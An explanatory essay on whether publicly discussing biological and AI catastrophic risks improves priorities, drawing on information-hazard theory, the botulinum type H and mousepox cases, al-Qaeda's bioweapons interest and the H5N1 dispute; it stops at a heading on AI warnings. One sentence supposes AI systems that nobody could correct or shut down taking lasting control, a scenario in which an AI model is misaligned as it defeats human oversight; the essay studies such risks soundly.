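# Does public discussion of biological and AI risks improve priorities, and how should priorities among global catastrophic risks be set?

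## What is the disagreement about discussing catastrophic risks in public?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide. Common examples are pandemics, nuclear war and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who study these risks disagree about how much to discuss them in public. Some think open discussion corrects a society's priorities and builds support for prevention. Others think it can draw dangerous people's attention to a threat, or frighten a government into spending money on the wrong things.

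Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) gathered 25 experts to write about dangers including biological weapons and general AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, gives the editors' rough threshold for a global catastrophe as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The threshold concerns only the size of an event, so a very unlikely event can qualify. Baum notes that risk in the general sense is probability multiplied by magnitude. A one in a thousand chance of 100 million deaths therefore carries the same expected loss (100,000 deaths) as a one in ten chance of 1 million.

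An existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 50 million people and was a global catastrophe, but humanity recovered. A pandemic would be an existential catastrophe if it left nobody alive, or too few people ever to rebuild. A cyberattack by AI systems that cut off power and food across several countries could kill millions without threatening the species. AI would cause an existential catastrophe if systems that nobody could correct or shut down took lasting control of the world's future, even if everyone survived. That outcome would not meet the definition in the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks* and which covers only extinction. Philosophers have not settled the term's exact scope either, and Greaves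 surveys several competing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

### Harm from true information

The cautious side takes much of its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excludes the harm that falsehoods do. He also says that he is cataloguing harms and has not weighed them against the benefits of information.

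He first sorts the hazards by what one person conveys to another. A data hazard comes from specific technical detail, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without that detail. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could drive a bomb may be enough to guide a developer who can work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are both already in libraries, because drawing attention to them raises the risk.

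Bostrom argues that discussing a risk publicly can help an adversary even when the information is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm and has to search among them for a good one. If officials spend years worrying aloud about one kind of weapon and hardly mention the others, they do part of that search for him. The better defenders get at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their published conclusions become to an attacker. "It's already on the internet" is therefore an incomplete defence of a warning. But clumsy suppression also attracts attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

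Two of Bostrom's other categories also apply to public warnings. Vivid description can trigger psychological reactions that dry prose would not, which he calls an evocation hazard. A subject that attracts cranks can also deter able researchers who fear for their reputations, which he classes as a signalling hazard.

### Two complaints under one name

People use "attention hazard" for any harm that comes of drawing attention to something, even something already known. That covers two quite different complaints.

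One concern is that public discussion attracts people who would misuse a dangerous technology or build it recklessly. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, apply Bostrom's definition of information hazards to biology and warn that even information that looks benign can indirectly cause harm. Writers on bioterrorism most readily cite a 1999 al-Qaeda message that credited the group's enemies with drawing its attention to biological weapons. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a guide to discussing biological risks, distinguish malicious actors from careless ones, who pick up an idea and pursue it without seeing the damage it could do. The person publishing can be careless too. Suppose twenty well-meaning researchers each hold the same sensitive finding, and nineteen judge it too dangerous to release. The twentieth, who most underestimates the harm, publishes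 it and so decides for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

The other complaint is that discussion causes misallocation by leading the public and funders to put the wrong risk first, so that money prevents less harm than it could elsewhere. Soon after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002) argued in *Bioterrorism Preparedness* that an exaggerated threat had diverted resources from essential public health. Bain and Cirincione (2006), in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, endorse a similar judgment by Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons. He wrote that the US government was using most of its relevant resources "to prepare for the wrong contingency" when a natural influenza pandemic was the more likely danger.

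Misallocation is hard to establish. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, compares the five Americans whom bioterrorism had killed so far that century with the estimated 99,000 who die each year after catching infections in hospital, but past deaths are a poor guide to a rare event that might kill millions. The best use of the next dollar depends on its marginal value, meaning the good that dollar would do, rather than the average good done by dollars already spent. Neglectedness, or how few resources already go to a problem relative to its size, is one clue to marginal value, since the first vaccine plant usually does more good than the tenth.

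In AI, the misallocation complaint is called the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI causing extinction reduces concern or resources for AI's current harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) adds that technology companies have a motive for such talk, since it can help them avoid pressing questions about copyright and surveillance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

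Whether discussing one risk can distract people from others is partly a psychological question. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people who worry more about one threat worry less about others. The "finite pool of attention" hypothesis is weaker: attention to one threat reduces attention to others, even if people worry about them just as much. Experiments with AI headlines have begun to test whether this happens.

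Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects, which helps to separate the two complaints. The first concerns attention hazards that strengthen an adversary, which he also calls enemy hazards. The second is closer to his distraction, biasing and information-burying hazards, in which true information distracts people, reinforces an existing bias or makes more relevant information harder to find. Part of the second complaint falls outside his scheme. If officials exaggerated the bioterrorist threat, as Leitenberg says, the problem was false information, and more accurate information would be a remedy.

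Making public discussion sober and accurate might not resolve the first complaint, that it helps adversaries. A critic of misallocation would want an accurate public ranking of the threats to which a country is most exposed, but Bostrom's adversary would Most like to read the same ranking. One such reader can be enough to prove the first complaint right, whereas the second, about misallocation, requires a shift among voters, or at least among the people who control a budget.

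The same event can still feature in both complaints. Crawford and colleagues give fears about the pace of AI development and investment as the best example of an attention hazard, because the attention brings in money and the money speeds up something dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), in setting out the distraction argument, also lists increased hype and investment among the supposed effects of talking about existential risk, but there the alleged harm is neglect of present problems. Evidence that the talk raised investment is therefore not enough to show either harm. Leitenberg makes both complaints about bioterrorism. He quotes the law professor David Koplow, who says it is bad if a government programme wastes money, worse if it distracts people from better approaches, and worst if it aggravates the problem. Koplow thought that the American bioterrorism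 programme did all three.

### How discussion is supposed to reduce risk

The argument for public discussion starts with the harm that silence can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats failure to communicate about existential safety as a type of risk, because people can't assess a danger together if they can't discuss it. By this reasoning, fear of information hazards could itself weaken joint research on safety. Crawford and colleagues briefly argue that politicians don't fund defences against risks the public is unaware of.

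That line depends on a chain of effects. Discussion has to win attention, and attention has to produce concern, which is how worried people say they are about a risk when asked. Concern has to raise the issue's salience, which is how high it ranks among the problems people name as important. Salience then has to change funding and law, and those changes have to reduce the risk.

Any of these links can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Suppose a survey questions 1,000 people before a television series about pandemics and again a month after it. The number who say they are very worried about a pandemic rises from 400 to 600. The survey also asks them to name the most important problem facing the country, with no list to choose from. The number who name pandemics rises only from eight to eleven, while nearly everyone else names prices, crime or housing. The series has raised concern, but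 the answers to the second question would give a finance minister little reason to change the budget.

Concern about an issue can be high while its salience is low, because a person can be very worried about a dozen things at once but can rank only one first. A poll that finds most people worried about AI or pandemics is therefore weak evidence that they would vote on the issue or give up anything else for it.

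The earlier and later links are no more reliable. Attention may not turn into serious concern. ARCHES quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who feared that media full of sensational science stories and Hollywood disasters would make it hard to persuade people that real catastrophes could happen. Funding, in turn, may not provide much of the protection it was meant to. Leitenberg counts $57 billion that the US government authorised for biological prevention and defence after the 2001 attacks, and argues that a large part of the billions spent on vaccines and drugs would have done more good against influenza.

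If each of the five links in the chain held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is made up, and the links surely affect one another. A warning can also bypass the public, for better or worse, by reaching the right official. Leitenberg reports that Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a biological attack, influenced Vice President Dick Cheney, whose office then drove the Bush administration's emphasis on bioterrorism.

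### What would count as evidence

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Counts of news stories and internet searches show whether a discussion got attention. Randomized experiments are the best way to test the step from attention to concern. Researchers randomly assign people to read a warning or something else, then ask both groups how worried they are. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce probably comes from the warning. But these experiments usually measure reactions within minutes of reading one article, while politics depends on what people still care about months later. Panel surveys, which repeatedly ask the same people the same questions, are better suited to the step from concern to salience, although without random assignment it is harder to tell what caused a change.

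To see whether a warning changed spending or law, researchers can compare budgets and statutes before and after it. Whether a policy prevents global catastrophes is the hardest effect to measure, because they are too rare for anyone to count how many it prevented. Researchers have to rely on intermediate measures, such as how fast a health system detects an outbreak or how much vaccine it can make.

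Before-and-after comparisons can't show what would have happened without a warning. Warnings about bioterrorism circulated in the United States through the 1990s, and biodefence spending eventually soared. But according to an article in Issues in Science and Technology, the dramatic increase came only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed settled the case for it. Those attacks were a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. To isolate the effect of the warnings, we would need to compare this outcome with an America that suffered the same attacks without a decade of warnings before them. The money might have come anyway, or it might have gone to something else because nobody had a biodefence plan ready.

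The same puzzle arises with AI, where investment and public worry rose together. This is consistent with the claim that talk of extinction increased investment. A simpler explanation, given in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, is that the release of ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry.

The harms of public discussion are no easier to trace than its benefits. A terrorist group that took up an idea after reading a warning might have come across it within a year anyway. A group that read the same warning and lost interest, or never heard of the idea because someone chose not to publish it, leaves no evidence for historians.

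## How could open discussion improve priorities and build prevention?

Supporters of open discussion argue that outsiders can correct an estimate of a risk only if they can see what it is based on, and that defenders have to know what they are defending against. They also argue that prevention needs people who will push for it, and that officials can't judge a policy if nobody will tell them the reasons for it. Some of these arguments support telling the whole public, but others only support telling more people than know now.

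### Finding mistakes

In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, announced the first new form of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. The US government has long regarded this bacterial poison as a possible weapon and stockpiles antitoxins against it. Arnon's team called the new form type H and reported that the available treatments did not neutralise it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put genetic sequences in a public database, but it let the team withhold this one for fear that somebody might use it to make a toxin for which no treatment existed.

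Federal scientists already knew of the discovery and wanted the bacterial strain to test the stockpile against it. According to NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Meanwhile, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that he was ready to "declare defeat" over what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. University researchers also lacked access. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence and said that even part of it would have improved diagnosis worldwide. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, told the journal that other laboratories could not evaluate the claim without the materials.

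Rummel correctly suspected that type H was only a hybrid of known toxins. NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reported that the stockpiled antitoxin worked against it. The full study, by scientists at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, appeared in June 2015. Its first author told CIDRAP, a news service on infectious disease at the University of Minnesota, that the two groups had used different antitoxin products, and she guessed that this might explain their different results. A second laboratory is well placed to notice this kind of problem.

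If the original claim had stood, it would have been a reason to spend money on a new antitoxin when the old one would work. The delay would have done even more harm if the claim had been correct. Lewis and colleagues point out that restricting access to the toxin and its sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment.

The case doesn't show that the sequence should have been public from the start. A few qualified laboratories found the mistake after they received the strain under controlled conditions. Government scientists published the sequence in December 2014, when they already knew that the CDC's early tests were reassuring. CIDRAP reported that Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the journal had sensibly spread the warning without the dangerous detail. But he also thought that other laboratories should have had the strain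 sooner, and that the team could have sent them the sequence in confidence. Even a reviewer who had opposed publishing without the sequence agreed that immediate release was too dangerous, and wanted the team to wait a year or two, until treatments existed, and then publish everything.

Publicity may still have helped. Private requests had failed for more than two years, yet the CDC had the strain about three months after the papers came out, though the timing could be a coincidence. Publicity also let Rummel and Johnson learn of the claim and challenge it.

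Publishing only part of the finding also had a drawback. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 bird flu research had recently been at the centre of another publication dispute, told the journalist Helen Branswell that laboratories elsewhere would not recognise the new strain from the published papers. A health official replied that even a little information mattered for diagnosing and treating botulism.

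Outside scrutiny can also catch a danger insiders have missed. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student who, in 1972, mentioned an experiment her laboratory was considering. Word reached another scientist, who warned the head of the laboratory about a hazard the group had not fully thought through. Vogel (2016), a scholar of science and security, proposes building scrutiny into government assessments of biological threats through forums in which a mediator would draw out the strengths and weaknesses of competing positions. She expects this to make the assessments more accurate and less politicised. Such a forum could achieve much of this in private, provided that it included people who disagreed.

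### Knowing what to defend against

Early in 2001, Australian researchers published a paper on mousepox, a virus of mice related to smallpox. While looking for a way to control mouse plagues, they had unexpectedly obtained a result suggesting that vaccination might not protect people against a deliberately altered smallpox virus. According to Cohen's *Designer Bugs* (2002), they were unsure whether to publish it.

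Opinion divided sharply, according to Lewis and colleagues. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Some critics saw only danger in telling the world how someone might manipulate smallpox. Another group at the same institution argued that the researchers could have predicted the result and should never have done the experiment. If that group was right, neither a capable adversary nor defenders would have learned much from the paper that they couldn't have worked out for themselves.

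Identifying a threat does not always persuade people to act on it, though. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford University, led a 1997 study of threats from new biology for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Critics told him the threats were too futuristic to be worth anyone's time. He told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved" by the mousepox paper, because people had needed at least one example to prompt them to act. On balance, he thought the researchers had "done us a service".

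Lewis and colleagues report that some experts go further and credit the mousepox paper with prompting efforts to develop drugs against smallpox, since it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough. This is hard to confirm, because the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters followed within the year. Scientific American's *Oral Drug Halts Smallpoxlike Virus in Mice*, published in 2002, attributes the intensified search for smallpox drugs to fears raised by those events. *Dual-use decision making* discusses the paper and the letters together in its account of how policymakers became aware that the same biological research can be used for good or ill. Perhaps the attacks led to the funding, and the paper was a reason to spend some of it on drugs as well as vaccine.

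Some of the people who credit the paper are not disinterested either. Mark Buller, a virologist at Saint Louis University, co-wrote the work that Lewis and colleagues cite on this point, and he ran a federally funded follow-up to the Australian experiment. He received hate mail when he presented the follow-up in 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor*, and replied that his whole purpose was to contribute to the country's biodefence. He may well have been right about the value of the work, but "defenders need to know" was now a reason for producing new hazardous knowledge, which needs more justification than disclosing something already found.

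The argument also leaves the intended audience unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* quotes a spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory. He thought it important to make scientists aware of what their discoveries could do, but said that this inevitably brought the same possibilities "to the attention of the unscrupulous". News of the mousepox result also spread well beyond scientists. Ron Jackson, who co-wrote the paper, believed that a *New Scientist* article had sensationalised the result and its link to biological weapons. Cohen thought the coverage confused the discussion that the paper should have helped, about how to gauge such threats and what to do about them. Virologists and health officials could have learned what they needed from the paper alone.

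### Building a constituency for prevention

The argument for a wider audience is partly economic. Protection from a pandemic is a public good, which means that it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for anyone else. As a hypothetical example, suppose an early-warning system costs a country of 100 million people $1 billion a year, or $10 each. If a pandemic would cost each person $5,000 and the system lowers the yearly chance of one by one percentage point, the average person pays $10 a year to avoid $50 in expected losses. But no individual can buy the system alone, and anyone who refuses to contribute is protected anyway.

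So a government has to pay, but prevention is hard to defend politically. When a minister closes a hospital, its patients know whom to blame, but closing the early-warning system has no visible effect for years. If she keeps it, nobody can name the people it saved. Public discussion could create a group of voters, doctors and journalists who understand what the system is for and would object to losing it.

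Discussion may also attract people to work on these risks. Crawford and colleagues argue that secrecy makes it harder for newcomers to find mentors, information and funding. They imagine a talented biology graduate who sees little discussion of the worst biological risks, decides that nobody takes them seriously, and works on something else. They do not say how many people have actually done this.

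Gregory Lewis, the first author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, disagreed with part of this in a comment on the guide by Crawford and colleagues. He wrote that a good biosecurity idea generally makes progress when its supporters persuade the relevant experts and build a coalition among them. The field already had billions of dollars and many able professionals, and much of what would help in a catastrophic outbreak would also help in an ordinary one. He and his colleagues sometimes found that others were already trying to do what they had in mind.

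Lewis also doubted that fear of information hazards was the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity involves powerful institutions with entrenched interests, and a clumsy advocate can alienate them or discredit a good proposal even when it contains nothing dangerous. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk that people who first meet an idea in a weak version may dismiss it when somebody later argues for it well.

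On Lewis's account, prevention can rely on the support of a small group of experts. That seems plausible for disease surveillance, which has a mature profession behind it. It is less convincing for a new risk that no established body of officials is responsible for managing, as was the case with advanced AI in 2023. Lewis himself says that winning over the people in power is perhaps the main obstacle to new policy. Public support might help persuade them, but the public would bring its own view of which threats matter.

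### Giving officials reasons they can check

Some of the loudest complaints about secrecy in biosecurity come from people who work on it. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Junior members of the field complain that they can't learn how senior members reached their conclusions, because the reasoning depends on scenarios the senior members consider too hazardous to share. Senior members also disagree about what is hazardous. So newcomers defer to a few people, several of them close to the field's main funder, and settle on a short list of approved projects without being able to say why those projects are better than the alternatives.

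Outsiders who are asked to pay for the projects are in a worse position to judge them. For example, stockpiling powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would require 80 million of them. At $500 each, they would cost $40 billion before storage and last about five years. A finance ministry could reasonably ask what sort of pandemic would make them necessary when ordinary masks cost so much less. A convincing answer may need the kind of detail that advocates are reluctant to write down.

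Secrecy also makes it harder to compare risks. Anyone dividing a budget between pandemics and AI needs some idea of how likely each is to cause a catastrophe, and how. People who worry about AI argue about their scenarios at length in public. If people who worry about biological risks say only that the danger is serious, a sceptical funder will probably give biology too little, while a deferential one may give it too much. One philosopher who suspected that the field had overstated existential risk from biology asked senior people for their evidence. He reports that they refused, and that they also rejected his suggestion that a government health agency or the CIA evaluate it independently.

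The toxin H affair shows that we can't assume a threat kept from the public will still reach the people who set budgets, even though officials with security clearances can examine secret threats. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity exists to advise the US government on such cases, but one of its members, David Relman, told a public radio reporter that none of them had heard of the work until someone sent it to him (WKNO 2013). The stated reason for the secrecy was also false. California's health department had told the media that federal agencies asked it to withhold the sequence, but after NPR obtained internal emails under the state's public records law, the department admitted to NPR that they had not.

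Some biosecurity specialists answer that the missing details rarely matter to policy. Faster detection of outbreaks is worth having whether the worst possible pandemic would kill a tenth of humanity or everyone. This is a good answer for choosing among biological defences, but it helps much less in choosing between a biological defence and work on AI, because the difference between a terrible pandemic and extinction could change the choice.

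### How unlikely can a risk be and still deserve attention?

People who can't check a warning still have to decide whether to take it seriously. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

Simple arithmetic shows how Price's principle works. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of investigating it, and *r* the chance that investigating would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen. Investigating is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*). Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of averting the disaster. If the loss would be $1 billion, the study is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 10% likely. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the probability need only exceed 1 in 10,000.

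The principle follows from the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room with a court. Doctors admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Courts instead let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price argues that, by the same reasoning, anyone who wants to set aside a warning of human extinction has a much heavier burden of proof than anyone who wants it examined.

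His main example of a failure to do this is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before the January 1986 launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that a seal might fail and kill the crew. The night before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they spent hours arguing for a delay. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had claimed to aim for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000, while the agency's own engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100.

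Price also criticizes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. As he quotes it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. Price says he isn't taking a side on how dangerous AI is. He argues that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss the worry with the certainty that such high stakes demand, when some of the field's leading scientists shared it. He calls such a dismissal "little short of reckless". He also objects to the editorial's suspicion of people's motives, because people often respond to unwelcome warnings that way.

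He is persuasive about the burden of proof, but he does not refute the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Talk of such a machine could have these effects even if the danger is real. Someone who was very worried about extinction and believed this claim would have a reason to raise the subject less often in public.

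An obvious objection to the principle is that it could justify alarm about anything. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward or threatens an enormous harm. However little you believe him, he can always name a stake large enough to make handing it over look like the better bet. Anyone could use the same reasoning to stop a rocket launch or a new medicine by describing a sufficiently awful outcome. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and says any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are very far from tiny.

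This second reply works if those claimed probabilities deserve some trust, which is much of what the critics dispute. Price accepts that they are rough and contested, but so were the probabilities in the *Challenger* case, and waiting for better ones is also a decision. Secrecy makes it harder to rely on expertise, because Price advises listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are", and that is harder to judge when they won't show their reasons.

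The principle also doesn't settle how much attention a risk should get. A hundred dangers could meet its threshold, and a government with money for ten programmes would still have to rank them, which requires knowing the marginal value of spending on each. Price acknowledges that finite time and money force choices, and recommends considering AI's immediate and long-term risks together to avoid inefficient specialisation. He also suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the species-threatening risk that people should accept from AI. But it's unclear whether a flight corresponds to one AI system, one year, or the whole technology, and a limit on acceptable risk doesn't determine how much to spend on staying below it.

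Whether to draw public attention to a risk depends partly on whether an enemy could use the information. The Thiokol engineers privately warned people who could have delayed the launch but didn't, so the engineers might have done better to tell the newspapers. Publishing their memo would have endangered nobody, because an enemy could do little with knowledge of a weak seal in a rocket. But a published account of the worst gap in a country's defences against disease could help an enemy considerably.

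## How can public warnings attract dangerous actors?

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book he had been reading on germ weapons. Despite the weapons' extreme danger, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying again and again that it was worried about how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, found the message on two computers he bought in Kabul in late 2001. The seller claimed that they came from the office of Atef, whom an American airstrike had just killed. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna describe the find in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

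Zawahiri and Atef started a chemical and biological programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The message is probably the best evidence for an attention hazard, because Zawahiri cited the warnings himself and had no reason to bluff when writing privately to a colleague. Pita and Gunaratna think he may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to dramatise a biological attack on Washington.

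Leitenberg concludes that overheated American talk about bioterrorism "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's biological weapons efforts. He adds that if a terrorist group ever succeeds with such a weapon, the people who kept advertising the idea will deserve much of the blame.

The message doesn't quite support that. Leitenberg dates al-Qaeda's effort from 1997, two years before Zawahiri wrote the message. The group wanted weapons of mass destruction well before Cohen's broadcast, and had set up a committee for them in the early 1990s. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that it also paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan that decade, hundreds of times what it later set aside for biological and chemical weapons. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Zawahiri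 would have heard about that attack even if no American official had mentioned biological weapons.

Even without the public warnings, al-Qaeda would very likely have looked for some means of mass killing, though it might have come to biology a little later. Changing the order in which it considered its options would still be a harm, and Bostrom had this harm in mind when he described officials doing part of an adversary's search.

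### From interest to capability

Zawahiri had heard that the weapons were simple to make, but his own people soon found otherwise. He recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to get a usable strain and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, who had a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar but abandoned it when US-led forces invaded Afghanistan in October 2001. Sufaat tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached there refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December. Leitenberg calls the whole effort "incompetent in the extreme".

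The claim that attracted Zawahiri was largely false, so it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. The exaggeration arguably did some good by sending al-Qaeda after something it couldn't produce, but exaggerating is still dangerous because a group with better scientists may hear the same claim.

Harmouch thinks that al-Qaeda came much closer, and writes that Ahmed and Sufaat did obtain strains and that only the invasion stopped them. A US government commission also concluded in 2005 that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had believed. Leitenberg thinks the claim about strains is wrong. Pita and Gunaratna, who interviewed intelligence officers involved in the arrests, say the programme kept failing to recruit scientists with the right access. Harmouch runs a consultancy that assesses threats for governments, so she has some interest in the threat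 being serious, though that doesn't make her wrong. Nobody in this dispute claims that al-Qaeda had a working weapon when it lost its laboratory, but it is unclear whether it would have had one after a few more years.

If warnings reliably attracted terrorists, we would expect many more bioweapons programmes after 2001, when American officials talked about bioterrorism constantly and the government spent tens of billions of dollars on it. Yet Leitenberg, writing in 2009, knew of no public sign that any other international terrorist group had begun one, which weakens his own thesis. He lists four significant attempts by people acting outside any state programme: a cult in Oregon in 1984, Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda, and the anthrax letters of 2001. Both cults acted years before Cohen's broadcast. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, who had worked at an Army biodefence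 laboratory for 27 years and would hardly have needed a politician's warning to get the idea. Of the four, only al-Qaeda is known to have credited a warning, but that evidence comes from a hard drive it left behind, and most groups leave no such record.

COVID-19 showed everyone that a pandemic could cripple a rich country. Harmouch quotes al-Qaeda's commentary on the pandemic, which described armies and security services "pinned down by an invisible enemy". A speech giving only this general warning therefore reveals less than it did in 1997, but one that identifies a particular weakness may still reveal a good deal.

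### The Geneva Protocol and Japan

Lewis and colleagues briefly mention an older example. When Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare at Geneva in 1925, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. According to Carus's *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (2017), almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians, killed by Japanese forces.

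In the usual account, Ishii Shirō, the army doctor who led the programme, told his superiors that nobody would ban a weapon that didn't work. That is a reasonable inference, but he could have reached the same conclusion without the treaty. Germany had already run a campaign of biological sabotage during the First World War, which Carus describes as the first that any state organised. A military power with its own bacteriologists could have learned from that example, or from ordinary medical science. Ishii was also lobbying for money, and the argument he used on officials may not have been what first interested him in biological weapons.

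The weakness of the Geneva Protocol may have mattered as much as the publicity. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that the treaty belonged to the laws of war and did not stop a country from acquiring or stockpiling germ weapons. Japan signed it but didn't ratify it until 1970. So Japan had accepted no limit on making these weapons, and its army could see that other powers feared them.

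Zanders also credits the Protocol with making chemical and germ warfare illegitimate, which helped lead to later treaties that banned the weapons altogether. Even if the Protocol encouraged Japan, we would have to weigh that against the governments it discouraged.

### Who learns something from a warning?

Al-Qaeda may have needed someone to suggest germ weapons but failed to use the idea, while Japan, which could use it, probably didn't need the suggestion.

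Lewis and colleagues draw a general rule from this difference. Publishing an easily discovered danger does little harm if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they already know about it or soon will, and publication helps defenders. But even an obvious idea can be risky to publish if the likely adversaries are many and unskilled, because plenty of them would never have thought of it.

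Suppose, as a made-up example, that five hostile states and 200 violent groups might take an interest in a weapon. Without a public warning, each state has a 95% chance of thinking of it and each group has a 2% chance. After the warning, every state has thought of it, and so have 10% of the groups. On average, the warning adds 0.25 interested states and 16 interested groups. If half of interested states succeed but only one interested group in 1,000 does, the warning adds 0.125 successful states and 0.016 successful groups. The states are the bigger worry, even though each would probably have thought of the weapon anyway. But if cheaper technology raises an interested group's chance of success to one in 100, the warning adds 0.16 successful groups, and the groups become the bigger worry.

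Nobody has good numbers for this calculation. Harmouch argues that the technical barriers are falling fast. Lewis and colleagues note that would-be attackers also need money, time, equipment and practical skills that people don't get from reading, none of which a warning provides.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks that experts easily forget how little other people know. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018), he argues that specialists already knew that work like one controversial virus experiment was possible, but most people would not have made the connection until news articles spelled it out. He deliberately left the references out of one paragraph because each citation makes a public hazard slightly easier to find. He still published the article, presumably because he judged that arguing openly for better safeguards was worth some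 extra attention.

### How an attempt at secrecy became news

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier described his H5N1 bird flu research at a conference in Malta. He submitted a paper on it to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature* on a different experiment that pointed to the same general conclusion. The US government had paid for the work, but its biosecurity advisory board considered the papers only when they were ready to publish. That December the board advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

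This made a dispute among specialists world news. Influenza researchers declared a moratorium, the Dutch government tried to apply export controls, and officials from several countries met to discuss a response. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, and both were published by the end of June. By then, anyone following the news knew which line of influenza research had most alarmed the US government's advisers.

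Lewis and colleagues argue that late attempts at secrecy often backfire. A public dispute spreads the information, shows hostile readers which approaches experts fear most, and rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations. After the dispute over H5N1, supporters of the research still thought health officials needed the results to watch for dangerous strains in birds, and opponents still thought the scientists were creating a risk rather than studying one.

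It's harder to say how much attention the dispute added. Papers on bird flu in two of the world's most widely read journals would have made the news anyway, and there is no public evidence that a hostile group noticed. The dispute also led to new rules for vetting similar experiments before anyone funds them, which might not have happened if the papers had come out without controversy. If a funder had raised the same objection before the experiments began, hardly anyone would have heard about it.

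### Did warnings about AI help to build it?

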